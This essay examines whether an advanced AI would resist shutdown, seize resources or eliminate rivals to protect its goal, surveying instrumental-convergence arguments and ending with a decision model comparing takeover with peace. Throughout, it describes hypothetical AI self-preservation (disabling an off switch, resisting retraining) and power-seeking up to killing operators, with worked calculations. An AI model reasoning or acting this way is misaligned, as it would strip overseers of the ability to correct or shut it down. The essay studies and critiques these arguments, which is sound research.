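# Would an AI Take Over or Eliminate Its Rivals to Protect Its Goal?

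## The claim that an AI would remove its rivals

People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence often treat an advanced AI as an agent, meaning a system that has a goal, predicts the results of its possible actions, and picks the action that best serves the goal. Some of them have concluded that a sufficiently capable agent would be dangerous almost regardless of its goal, because others could get in its way and it would try to control or destroy them. Those others would include the humans who built the AI, other AIs and any alien civilisations that exist.

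The reasoning has three steps, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together:

1. Interference by others threatens the AI's goal, so the AI has a reason to prevent interference.
2. Control over its surroundings is the best way to prevent interference.
3. To get that control, the AI has to subdue or destroy its rivals.

Here, "interference" means anything another agent does that makes the AI achieve less of its goal. A "rival" is any agent, whether human, artificial or alien, that could interfere and might have a reason to. A "takeover", the outcome of step 3, means the AI has gained enough control that rivals can no longer interfere, whether or not they survive.

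Someone who accepts only step 1 should expect an AI to try to prevent being switched off. Someone who also accepts step 2 should expect it to gather power, though it might do so the way a large company does, by being useful and getting rich. Only someone who accepts step 3 as well should expect it to act against anyone.

### An AI that makes paperclips

The standard example in this literature is an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. Paperclips are its final goal, meaning that it values them for their own sake. It needs steel and electricity to make them, so obtaining these becomes an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because doing so helps it achieve the final one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including survival and acquiring resources. In *Instrumental Convergence*,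 a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to driving, where people head for many different destinations but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel.

How would such an AI decide what to do about a threat? In the standard model of a rational agent, it maximises expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a value (here, the number of paperclips), multiplies each value by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each plan open to it, and picks the plan with the highest total. In notation close to that of Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the plan it picks is

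π* = argmax over π of E[U | π],

where π ranges over the available plans and U is the agent's utility function, the rule that assigns values to outcomes.

An example with invented numbers shows how step 1 follows from this. Suppose the AI will make 1,000 paperclips this year if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off on the first day, and suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance they will. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 paperclips. Now suppose it could disable the switch and so run for certain, but would make 50 fewer paperclips because of the time and materials this took. It can then expect 950. If these are its only two plans, the AI disables the switch, and it would still do so if it lost any number of paperclips below 200. The calculation counts only paperclips, so the AI needs no fear of death or grudge against its operators. Arbital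 compares this to airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to get somewhere and have no separate urge to buy tickets.

But doing nothing is rarely the only alternative. Suppose the AI could instead put 10 paperclips' worth of effort into showing its operators how well the factory is running, which would cut the chance of a shutdown to 2 per cent. This third plan is worth 980 − 10 = 970 paperclips and leaves the switch connected. To predict that the AI will use a strategy, we need to show that it is better than all the others, not just that it would help. Arbital illustrates this with a traveller who wants to reach San Francisco. A $20,000 ticket would get her there, but we shouldn't expect her to buy it if someone else sells one for $400.

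### Omohundro and Bostrom

The modern argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot, without special precautions, would resist being turned off and would acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He defined a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so the original claim was about what happens by default.

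In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his conference talk on the paper, Omohundro explained why he expected powerful AIs to maximise expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its petrol, and other agents can exploit it. An AI able to rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them. It would also guard its utility function closely, because a future version of itself with a different goal would spend its existence working for something else.

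A later piece, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), explicitly takes the step from self-protection to violence. Its chess robot first forms the subgoal of preventing anyone from unplugging it. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it then forms the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". Omohundro explains that the chess goal attaches no negative weight to murder. The argument goes straight from step 1 to step 3. The piece also lists ways an AI might get hold of what others own: "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Omohundro does not say there what would determine whether an AI chose trade or murder. He proposes giving AIs cooperative goals and building laws and enforcement around them, as human societies do for their own dangerous members.

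In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro also complains that people resist a simple argument: a system whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up screaming, red in the face. The argument is simple, but it covers only step 1.

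Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a more careful version of the argument. Bostrom (2012) defends two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a highly intelligent AI could still have the final goal of making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with many different final goals would likely share certain instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping their final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom dislikes calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

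Bostrom concludes that an AI that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". He adds in a footnote that humans might count as such threats and certainly count as physical resources. He repeated the pi example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a much wider public. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* shows that the book's case also depends on the premise that an AI that had improved itself to superintelligence could bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control.

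In the pi passage, "eliminate" does not have to mean killing, because a threat also disappears when the agent behind it loses the ability to act on it. Bostrom also attaches a condition. The AI turns on humanity if and when it expects to get more decimals of pi by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate. This is the same calculation as in the paperclip example, with larger stakes, and the result depends on the inputs.

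### Kinds of interference and kinds of response

A rival can interfere with the paperclip AI in four ways.

- It can shut the AI down, or destroy it.
- It can change the AI's goal. If engineers retrain the AI to make staples, then by its present goal the result is almost as bad as a shutdown, since a capable machine now turns steel into the wrong thing. Omohundro's chess robot would resist even an added interest in checkers, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom thinks goal preservation may matter more than survival to software that can copy itself: an exact copy carries on the work, and an altered original does not.
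- It can compete for resources. A car manufacturer that buys up the steel has interfered, though it may never have heard of the AI.
- It can create a stronger competitor. A laboratory with no power over the paperclip AI today might build a more capable staple AI tomorrow, and the staple AI could then do any of the other three things.

The fourth kind expands the set of rivals considerably, to include anyone who might someday build something dangerous. An AI guarding against them would have to act long before the danger arrived.

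The AI also has several possible responses, which differ in what becomes of the rival:

| Response | What the paperclip AI does | The rival afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Conceals its goal, or keeps copies of itself where nobody will look | Free, but unaware of the AI's aims or whereabouts |
| Deter | Lets it be known that it will retaliate | Able to interfere, at a price |
| Bargain | Offers its operators a share of the profits if they leave the switch alone | Able to interfere, with a reason not to |
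| Merge | Agrees with the staple AI that both will pursue a weighted mix of paperclips and staples | Working for the joint goal |
| Subdue | Seizes the switch, the laboratories and the weapons | Alive, unable to interfere |
| Destroy | Kills its operators, erases the staple AI | Gone |

An AI that subdued or destroyed every rival would have taken over. Only destroying them would count as eliminating them in the ordinary sense, and an AI could take over without destroying any of them.

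Omohundro and Bostrom both mention gentler responses to rivals, usually in passing. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, with the observation that an AI might deliberately add a taste for retribution to its utility function and show its opponents the change so that they believe its threats. Bostrom describes a similar approach to deals, in which an agent that others do not trust might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal and let them verify it. Omohundro adds that an AI facing defeat would rather accept changes that preserve some of its goals than be completely destroyed. A victor may therefore be able to rewrite a beaten AI instead of erasing it.

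An AI could also kill people for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the threat they describe comes from indifference, not malice, and the second half of Bostrom's footnote, on humans as physical resources, makes a similar point. Villagers with no means of hindering the paperclip AI might still live on top of iron ore it could use. They would be in danger because of the ore, and the argument that an AI would remove threats does not cover that danger.

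### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

An AI that completed a takeover would be a singleton, but Bostrom's examples also include a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic. He says a singleton could arise without conquest, for instance if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers gave one another preferential treatment. A singleton can contain an enormous number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A superintelligent machine in that position might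 only enforce a few background conditions, and its subjects might hardly notice it.

So it is possible to reach supremacy with no threats left, as step 2 recommends, without doing what step 3 describes. Bostrom says several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but he would not count a world government as one if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach of Earth. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He also warns that trying to create one by force, against opponents with significant powers of their own, could be costly and risky.

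### What would have to be true

Step 1 requires an AI that has a goal about the future and chooses plans by their expected effect on that goal. The AI must also understand its situation. According to Arbital, it must know that it is a program and that programs do better on more hardware before it can see why more computing power would be useful. However, training that happened to reward the results of extra computing power could produce the same behaviour without that understanding. The AI's rivals must have a real chance of interfering, and preventing this must help the goal more than it harms it. Finally, the goal must not already allow for the interference. An AI whose goal was to make exactly as many paperclips as its operators wanted would lose nothing by stopping when they asked it to.

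Step 2 requires control to beat the alternatives, and to do so across most goals and situations if the conclusion is to cover AIs in general. Arbital suggests, as an admittedly arbitrary threshold, that a strategy is convergent if it contains the best available plan for at least 90 per cent of a large class of simple utility functions. Theorems about power-seeking address a version of this question for formal decision problems. Whether a strategy qualifies depends heavily on how broadly it is described. It is hard to think of a plan that yields more paperclips by never acquiring any resources, but easy to think of one that beats mining with pickaxes. "Kill the operators" is a narrower description than "control the surroundings", so it needs more support.

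Step 3 requires the most assumptions. The AI must be able to win, which in the simplest version of the argument means that it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete control if it chooses. It must also expect subduing its rivals to produce more paperclips than hiding, deterring, bargaining or merging, even after accounting for the losses from a fight and the chance of defeat. For the AI to go further and destroy its rivals, they must be worth less to it alive than the resources needed to keep them under control.

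In Arbital's comparison of conquest and trade, a paperclip maximiser could obtain 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached, and no amount of trading with humans under existing property law seems likely to match that. But the figure assumes an "initially unopposed" superintelligence, which nobody can resist at the start. Bostrom concedes that where other superintelligences might exist, an AI's instrumental reasons are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

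## Why many goals give a reason to seek control

Step 1 of the argument is easy to accept for shutdown but less obvious for retraining. If engineers want to retrain the paperclip AI to make staples, it will afterwards judge its work by the number of staples, so why should it object beforehand?

The usual argument is that an AI would judge retraining by its present goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would make 1,000 next year if the engineers left it alone, but 3,000 staples and no paperclips if they retrained it. It should then prefer any plan that prevents the retraining and still lets it make some paperclips.

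Protecting a goal does not always help an agent achieve it. J. Dmitri Gallow (2023), in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes the goal back. If the agent protected its goal by avoiding the buttons, it would never press the left one. In more ordinary cases, an agent that gives up its goal achieves less of it.

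### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends. They distinguish this from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence can appeal only to means-rationality, because it is meant to cover AIs with any final goal. They argue that before an agent abandons a goal, it has not yet failed to take the means to it, and that afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

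In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, a critic answers with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic thinks that if she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and has to keep the goal to get one.

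The paper anticipates this reply and calls it the "delay objection". It accepts that an agent would normally be irrational to deprive itself now of means it will need later. Marian, for example, shouldn't throw away her paint on the first evening. But the paper makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, nobody is trying to paint it. The critic responds that an agent is irrational if it neglects the means, no matter when the failure comes. This seems right, because on the first evening Marian can foresee that the wall will stay unpainted whether she throws away the paint or gives up the goal.

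Another participant in the LessWrong discussion puts the disagreement into two formulas. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_t the agent's values at time t, and t₀ the moment of choice. An agent might maximise either

E[Σ V_t₀(s_t)] or E[Σ V_t(s_t)],

summed over all future times. With the formula on the left, it judges the whole future by its present values. The paperclip AI then compares 1,000 paperclips with none and resists the retraining. With the formula on the right, it judges each moment by the values it will have at that moment, so it compares a score of 1,000 with a score of 3,000 and welcomes the engineers. It would do even better to give itself some goal that takes no effort at all. The participant finds this a strange sort of agent and doubts that anyone has yet described a satisfactory one that is indifferent to changes in its goal.

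Southan replies that the paper takes no position on utility functions and does not predict what any agent will do. He grants that keeping a goal is usually rational and denies only that it is required, which makes the argument much less reassuring. A standard expected-utility maximiser uses the left-hand formula, and it follows arithmetically that such an agent preserves its goal. The argument still supports the narrower point that resistance to retraining comes from being this kind of agent, and somebody would have to show that training produces such agents. The participant who presented the formulas thinks it probably will, because humans are roughly like that and current AIs seem to be a bit like that too. Southan finds this plausible, but notes that it rests on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make.

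### Taking resources from places the AI does not care about

Survival and goal preservation are defensive aims, but Step 2 requires a reason for the AI to take control of things, including things unrelated to its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to provide one with a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

In the paper's model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent has a stock of resources, such as energy or technology, and divides them among the regions at each time step. Its possible actions in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of all the regions, and it follows the feasible plan with the highest utility. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

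Whether the agent takes resources from a region it does not care about depends on whether the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch": a series of actions there that uses up no resources on balance and at some point yields new ones. They prove that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan involves taking resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside help, every optimal plan involves taking some. This holds even if the agent cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

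They illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells, each containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

In a small example, an agent and humans each have a region of four cells. The agent wants 1s in its own region, which starts as 0000. The humans' region starts as 0110, and the agent gives that region no weight. If the agent uses only its own region, it has to burn two cells to flip the other two, so it finishes with two 1s. If it burns the humans' four cells instead, it can flip all of its own and finish with four. If the agent also values the pattern 0110, every optimal plan still burns some of the humans' cells unless the pattern is worth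 at least as much to it as two 1s.

An agent with its own preferences about the humans' region does little to help them. If it also wants 1s there, it will flip or burn the cells until at most one 0 is left, and the humans wanted neither 1111 nor XXXX.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that resources are so plentiful that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. In the model, the agent takes Earth's resources even when there are plenty elsewhere, unless taking them would use up more resources than it gains. They think this exception is unlikely to apply, because each square metre of Earth's land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent trades with humans only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

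The theorems give an AI a reason to take over a region only if doing so yields more resources than it uses. Cells in the Bit Universe do not fight back, but people could, and their resistance could make taking their region use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model covers other agents only insofar as the AI can predict the results of its actions when those agents are present. They also say that the model describes a maximiser that can find the best plan, and may be little help in predicting which plans a more limited system would find.

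### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what share of possible goals would make it best to keep options open, rather than following one agent through its plans. Thorstad describes their model and then criticises it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

The agent moves between states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Suppose the agent can either enter shutdown, a single state it can never leave, or enter a room from which it can go on to any one of three final states, A, B or C, and stay there. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be distributed over shutdown, A, B and C in 24 ways. Shutdown is best only in the 6 where it gets the 4. In the other 18, the agent does best to enter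 the room. The agent therefore does better by staying on under three quarters of the versions of this reward function, because it stays on in three of the four final states.

The general theorem is weaker, because states can have equal rewards. If three of the states are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0, the agent is often indifferent between the room and shutdown, though it never strictly prefers shutdown. Turner and colleagues consider two branches that do not lead into each other, where one offers everything the other offers, after some relabelling of the states. They prove that at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the branch with more options as favour the other.

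They also define a state's power as the value the agent can expect to get from there on, averaged over reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the entrance to the room has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

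So a randomly chosen goal is more likely than not to favour staying on, at least in environments structured like this one. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their theorems don't establish this, and the fork example has no other agents to harm.

### Four definitions of power

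Both models make fairly specific assumptions, one about regions and the other about rewards that add up over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) wanted a result that depends less on such details. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, with choices at some points and chance events at others, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. It can have any utility function over those outcomes. At each point, the agent has a set of lotteries available, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. Tarsney defines having more power as having a wider range of lotteries available.

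We know nothing about this agent's goal, so Tarsney draws its utility function at random. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome over another, excludes no utility function in advance, and almost never yields an agent that likes all outcomes equally. He distinguishes three degrees of convergence. When offered two options, the agent may be at least as likely to pick the one with more power as the other (weak convergence), more likely to pick it than the other (strict), or practically certain to pick it (absolute). To count, a degree of convergence must hold for every way of drawing the utility function that meets his assumptions.

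"Wider range" can mean several things, and he tries four of them.

| Definition | Option A gives more power than option B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | A offers all of B's lotteries and everything close to them, in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we swap some outcomes for others | Weak |
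| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we swap some outcomes for others | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose option A lets the agent choose between tea and coffee, and option B offers only tea. An agent that prefers coffee takes A. An agent that prefers tea can get it from either option, so it picks at random. If agents are equally likely to prefer tea or coffee and none is indifferent between them, they choose A three times out of four. Interiority is closer to what money or computing power provides. It improves the agent's chances of getting whatever it might want, so any agent with preferences will choose it, and will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

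The permuted versions compare menus with different items, such as tea alone against coffee or juice. More agents usually choose the longer menu, but Tarsney has a counterexample. Going up gives a 1/2 chance of a first outcome, 1/3 of a second and 1/6 of a third. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference would go down for either lottery alone. The two directions are therefore equally popular, even though down has the longer menu.

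Several of the usual instrumental goals fit these definitions. Survival never reduces an agent's options, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get whatever it would have got by being destroyed. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney admits that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so that neither option includes all the possibilities of the other.

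Could a better definition of power rank those options too? Tarsney proves that none can, if the ranking is to predict what agents choose. Take four outcomes and two options:

- Excluding: the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3.
- Boosting: the agent raises one outcome to probability 1/2 and gets each of the other three with probability 1/6.

Suppose an easy-to-please agent values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. It prefers to exclude the bad outcome, which guarantees it a value of 1, because boosting a good outcome gives it an expected value of only 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, prefers to boost the good outcome because that gives it an expected value of 1/2, compared with 1/3 from excluding a bad one.

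Suppose we rank excluding as the more powerful option. If nearly all agents are hard to please, nearly all of them will choose the option with less power. If we reverse the ranking, the same problem arises when nearly all agents are easy to please. Ranking the options as equally powerful also fails, because a random agent should then be equally likely to choose either, and it isn't in either population. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we can't tell which population we are dealing with. So for some choices, we can't use "the AI will seek power" to predict what the AI will do until we know something about what it wants.

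### How weak the bias may be

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent AI has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw. He still thinks the usual inference is too quick. Bostrom argues that because resources would be valuable for an AI to have, it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, since it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop new technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

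Gallow's model assigns an independent random value to each way the world could turn out. An agent with these random values is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, because every set of desires that favours plan A has a mirror image, with good and bad reversed, that favours plan B by the same amount. The model still produces three biases in the agent's choices.

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, assuming the random values follow a bell curve. An act with a certain result gets the full value of one outcome, which might be extreme, while an act with many possible results gets an average, which tends towards the middle. The agent chooses the act with the highest value, and that value is usually an extreme one. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the most favoured has a 38 per cent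 chance of being chosen and the least favoured has a 29 per cent chance.

The agent also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can keep or change them before taking one of two prizes, and the changed desires would certainly make it take the second. Changing its desires leads to one possible future, while keeping them leaves a choice between two. If the values of all three futures are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

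Finally, the agent leans towards choices that lead to more choices later. Imagine a game that offers ten prizes, one a day, and ends when the agent takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent passes up the first one nine times out of ten. This bias is strong, but Gallow shows that it differs from a bias towards staying alive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so, all else equal, an agent that settles on a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

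He doubts that any of this makes an AI likely to exterminate humanity. A future without people might contain fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing decisions on us, and a plan to get rid of people would depend on their unpredictable response. An outcome can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

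A commenter on the draft raises a good objection to the result about pairs of plans. In a very long game, one early move, improving technology, might make every later move ten times as effective. Any two plans might then be equally likely to beat each other, and still nearly all of the best plans might begin by improving technology. This can happen, as in the game with the prizes, where all ten plans are equally good bets but nine of them begin by waiting. Gallow replies that plans to gain power would benefit from being more numerous but suffer from being less predictable, and that he has no idea which effect would be larger in the commenter's game. This leaves the size of the bias towards power unknown, so it doesn't establish that the bias is small.

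### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that often pass under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

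Agents have several goals at once, and something that serves one of them very well can be terrible for the rest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because most people don't find that prospect appealing.

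A single-minded paperclip maximiser has no such scruples, so the risk depends largely on whether anyone will build one. Thorstad considers the worry that training will leave AIs with badly mistaken goals, and accepts that training produces errors. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have a mistaken goal, and nobody would need to fear it. He thinks broader training makes the gross errors rarer, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research when told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. That is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question does not tell us much about what an agent would do with real tools and a goal to achieve.

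His objections to Turner and colleagues are more fundamental. He points out that their theorems concern shutdown, and that avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity. An AI might want to avoid shutdown so that it can save the whales, for example.

He also shows that the counting argument is fragile by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the fork example, if Dreamland has nine final states and the room has three, then nine in twelve arrangements of different rewards favour Dreamland, and by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If that is right, we have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If it is wrong, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent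 will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. Anyone who relies on the count has to say why the outcomes on one side differ in ways the agent is likely to care about. That seems easier to argue for an AI that could do many different things with the physical world than for one in Dreamland, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations of his values would rank a crime highest, but he would be no more likely to commit one. An AI's values come from its training, so to predict what it will do, we need to know which other values that training could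 easily have produced.

Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) also criticises the argument. He considers two accounts of what it means to promote a goal, and argues that accepting either undermines the argument's alarming conclusion.

Tarsney says that he has defended only one premise of the argument for catastrophe. He does not claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he accepts that they may turn out to have values that make them averse to power or safe to trust with it. But he also says that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" is less reassuring if one failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

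### Absolute power, and power over others

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goal, because an agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome. Almost absolute power is almost as good, because small changes in the probabilities the agent can achieve make only small changes in its expected utility.

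Suppose the agent in the four-outcome example also had a third option, which let it pick any outcome and get it with probability 0.99, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the others. The hard-to-please agent would value this option at 0.99, nearly twice what it could get by boosting. The easy-to-please agent would turn it down, because the option offers slightly less than 1 in expectation and the agent can already be sure of 1 by excluding the bad outcome. This is consistent with Tarsney's conclusion that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

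He also thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what future AIs will do if they live in a world with many powerful parties, as humans do now. Perhaps none of them could get anywhere near absolute power in such a world. Trying to gain power would be risky, and it would rule out other things an agent might want, as a political career rules out a quiet private life. The case for step 2 therefore weakens as an AI's chance of overcoming everyone else falls.

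All of these results concern power for the agent itself, and an agent that seeks power doesn't always have to take it away from others. Tarsney gives the example of some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. By Tarsney's definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza, since each could get any toppings just by asking. None of them has to weaken the others to have that power.

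When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, an agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. For example, the paperclip AI can't be certain it will keep running while its operators can turn it off and might want to. To make certain, it would have to take that power from them. If it only persuades them not to use the off switch, they keep it. Similarly, using a resource deprives others of it only in some cases. Once the agent has burnt a cell in the Bit Universe, nobody else can use it, but the agent can learn a fact without anyone else forgetting it.

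Tarsney leaves open the formal problem of when an agent that seeks power will also seek to disempower others. Even an agent that would gain by disempowering others has to consider what it would lose by fighting them and how likely it is to be defeated.

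## How an AI would choose between attack and bargaining

Suppose the paperclip AI wants control over its surroundings, as step 2 predicts, and its operators stand in the way. Should it attack them? Put the outcomes on a scale where defeat is worth 0 to the AI and unopposed control is worth 1. Let p be its chance of winning, c the cost of fighting and v the value it expects from peace. Then attacking pays only if

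p − c > v.

If an AI values victory at 1 and defeat at 0, has a 60% chance of winning, and would lose 0.1 in the fighting, it can expect 0.5 from an attack. It should attack if peace is worth 0.4 to it, and keep the peace if peace is worth 0.55. This loss includes everything the fight uses up or destroys, such as steelworks the AI would have liked to own.

The value of peace matters as much as the odds. If the AI expects its operators to retrain it tomorrow, v is close to 0, and at a cost of 0.1 even a 15 per cent chance of winning justifies an attack. If they let it make 95 per cent of the paperclips it could make on its own, it should leave them alone even if it is certain to win, because fighting would bring it down to 0.9. (An AI with a satiable goal, which modest resources achieve almost completely, could be in this position without owning much.)

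This section holds the balance of power fixed, so that waiting makes neither side stronger.

### The confrontation question

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a version of this choice in which the value of peace depends on the risk of shutdown. His AI earns a reward of 1 in every time step while it runs, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. As long as humans are in charge, there is a probability h in each step that they shut the AI down for good. The AI can end this risk by taking over, which costs it C once, along with that step's reward. If it never takes over, it can expect a total of

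1/(1 − γ(1 − h)),

and if it takes over at once, it can expect

γ/(1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth 50.25 steps of reward and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward the AI gives up to take over, beyond the one step it loses. The AI therefore takes over if C is less than 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, C must be less than about 3.74. If C is zero, the AI takes over whenever γ is above a threshold, which is about 0.91 for a 1 per cent risk. An AI with γ = 0.5 discounts the future so heavily that it would leave humans in charge even at a 50 per cent risk of shutdown per step.

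Saklakov then adds humans who know the AI's incentives and can either trust it or shut it down first. He concludes that peace can last only if taking over would leave the AI worse off, because otherwise the humans expect a betrayal and shut the AI down before it happens. He models an aligned AI, one whose goals fit with human interests, by making C so large that the AI never attacks, so his result that aligned AIs keep the peace is true almost by definition.

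His pessimism about the other AIs comes largely from assuming that a takeover always succeeds and that the risk of shutdown stays the same whatever the AI does. If an attempt could fail and leave the AI with nothing, then in the example with γ = 0.99 the AI would need a chance of success of about 51 per cent before even a free attempt was worthwhile. If the humans cut the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the most reward the AI would give up for a takeover would fall from 48.75 to about 8. If they cut it to zero, even a free takeover would leave the AI worse off, since it would lose a step's reward and gain nothing.

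The AI's whole incentive to take over comes from a risk that the humans control. They might not want to give up the off switch entirely, since they would then have no remedy against an AI that behaved badly. Still, both sides could gain if the humans promised to use the switch less readily and the AI left it alone, but the model does not allow for such a deal.

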